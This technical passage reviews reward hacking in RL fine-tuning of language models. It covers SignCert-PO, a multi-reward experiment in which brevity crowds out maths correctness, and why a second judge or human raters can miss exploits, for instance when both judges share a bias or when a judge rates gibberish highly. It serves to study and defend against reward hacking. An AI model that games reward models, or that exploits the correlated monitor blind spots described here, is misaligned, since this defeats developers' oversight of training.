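A scalar reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers $h$, called features, and its last layer multiplies them by a list of weights and adds them up. If the weights shift by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$, the advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ changes by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average features. The smallest shift that could bring the advantage to zero is therefore

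$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

and training replaces the advantage with its worst case, $(1-\epsilon/\Delta_j)\,A_j$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and two summaries both lie at a distance of 2 from the average. An advantage of +1 becomes +0.5, but an advantage of +0.2 becomes −0.3. The method therefore reverses the most fragile updates instead of merely shrinking them. A setting fixes what share of responses this affects, and in one test it was 40%.

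The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO without division | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
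| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started, and SignCert-PO reversed that decline. For summaries, the large gain came with the smallest model. When the penalty for drift was very weak, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so SignCert-PO doesn't replace that penalty.

Ono and colleagues used the gold model's verdicts to choose the settings for every method. Developers usually wouldn't have such a model, since they would train on it directly if they did, so the gains may be smaller in practice. The team also tested only scalar reward models. The method might be adaptable to generative verifiers, which compute the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from a similar list of features, but those features would change with each written critique.

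A deeper limit is that the calculation measures how fragile an advantage is, not whether it is wrong. A reward model that strongly and consistently overrates long responses gives them large advantages that no small shift would reverse, and SignCert-PO would leave these almost unchanged.

### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Developers often add a second reward, for brevity or format, to the main one. Training can then go wrong even if each reward is sensible. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Multi-Reward Hacking* by comparing two kinds of behaviour. One aims at the easy reward, which it always earns, and also earns the hard reward 10% of the time. The other aims at the hard reward, which it earns 91% of the time, and also earns the easy one 10% of the time. Their average totals are 1.10 and 1.01, so training on the sum favours the first behaviour even though it usually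 fails at the main task.

In one experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct maths answers and for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The success rate in the table is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Success rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
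| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Lowering the weight of brevity to 10% didn't help, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the low weight whenever all the answers to a problem are wrong. This division can't be the whole explanation, because equal weights also failed without it (21.2%).

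The last row is their remedy, trust-anchored gating. For a main reward $R_P$ and a second reward $R_A$, both 0 or 1, it uses

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. This works much like the gate for essential criteria in a rubric. It made answers 44% shorter but lowered accuracy by about five points.

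The method chooses the main reward by training a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps and picking the reward that changed the policy least. In the two-reward experiments with the Qwen models, this picked correctness every time. On subjective tasks it could pick a useless reward, because a verifier that gave every story a 7 would not change the policy at all and would be picked. The experiments cover only maths and programming, where the main reward came from an answer key or from tests. When the main reward is a generative verifier's score for a story, the gate stops the policy from making up for a bad score by being brief, but it can't stop the policy from exploiting the verifier.

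### What a second judge can miss

A simple way to monitor for exploitation is to have a second judge, not used in training, score a sample of outputs every few hundred steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting something that only the training judge overrates. The gold judge's scores revealed this exploitation in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, and Claude's scores revealed the overrating in the medical runs.

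The check fails when both judges make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues prove this for their own method. If an exploit adds the same amount to both scores, such as two extra points for long stories, the gap between the scores stays the same, so no test based on the gap can detect it. Using a judge from another company helps only partly, since Kohli found errors almost as correlated across model families as within them, and GPT-4.1 was misled by the same outputs as gpt-oss-120b. In *Writing-Zero*, too, a public benchmark's judge gave its highest score to a model that wrote gibberish.

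A held-out judge also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose a setting or a checkpoint. Choosing this way applies much weaker pressure than training on the judge's scores, but it still favours runs that the judge happens to overrate.

People can catch exploits that all the judges miss. None of these studies tested regular human ratings during training; the closest is Liu, Yu and colleagues, who read about 100 outputs. A small sample is enough to find an obvious exploit. If a share $p$ of outputs contains it, someone who reads $n$ outputs has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of seeing it at least once. Reading 45 outputs gives a 90% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 5% of them, but the same chance of finding one that appears in 1% requires reading 230.

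When the outputs are read matters as much as how many are read. In the reasoning-judge study, the gold scores climbed slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Someone who read outputs only at step 500 might have found little wrong, so a sudden jump in the scores is a good reason to read the outputs again.

Slow changes are harder for people to see. If raters compare 200 pairs of stories from this week's policy and last week's, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a small decline each week could pass unnoticed. Comparing each week's stories with those from the starting policy would eventually reveal the accumulated decline. Raters would easily notice oversaturated or darkened images in such a comparison, but they would have trouble noticing the effects of a preference they share with the verifier, which may well have learned it from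 people like them. If both prefer confident, polished prose, the ratings will rise along with the reward even as the stories become more alike.
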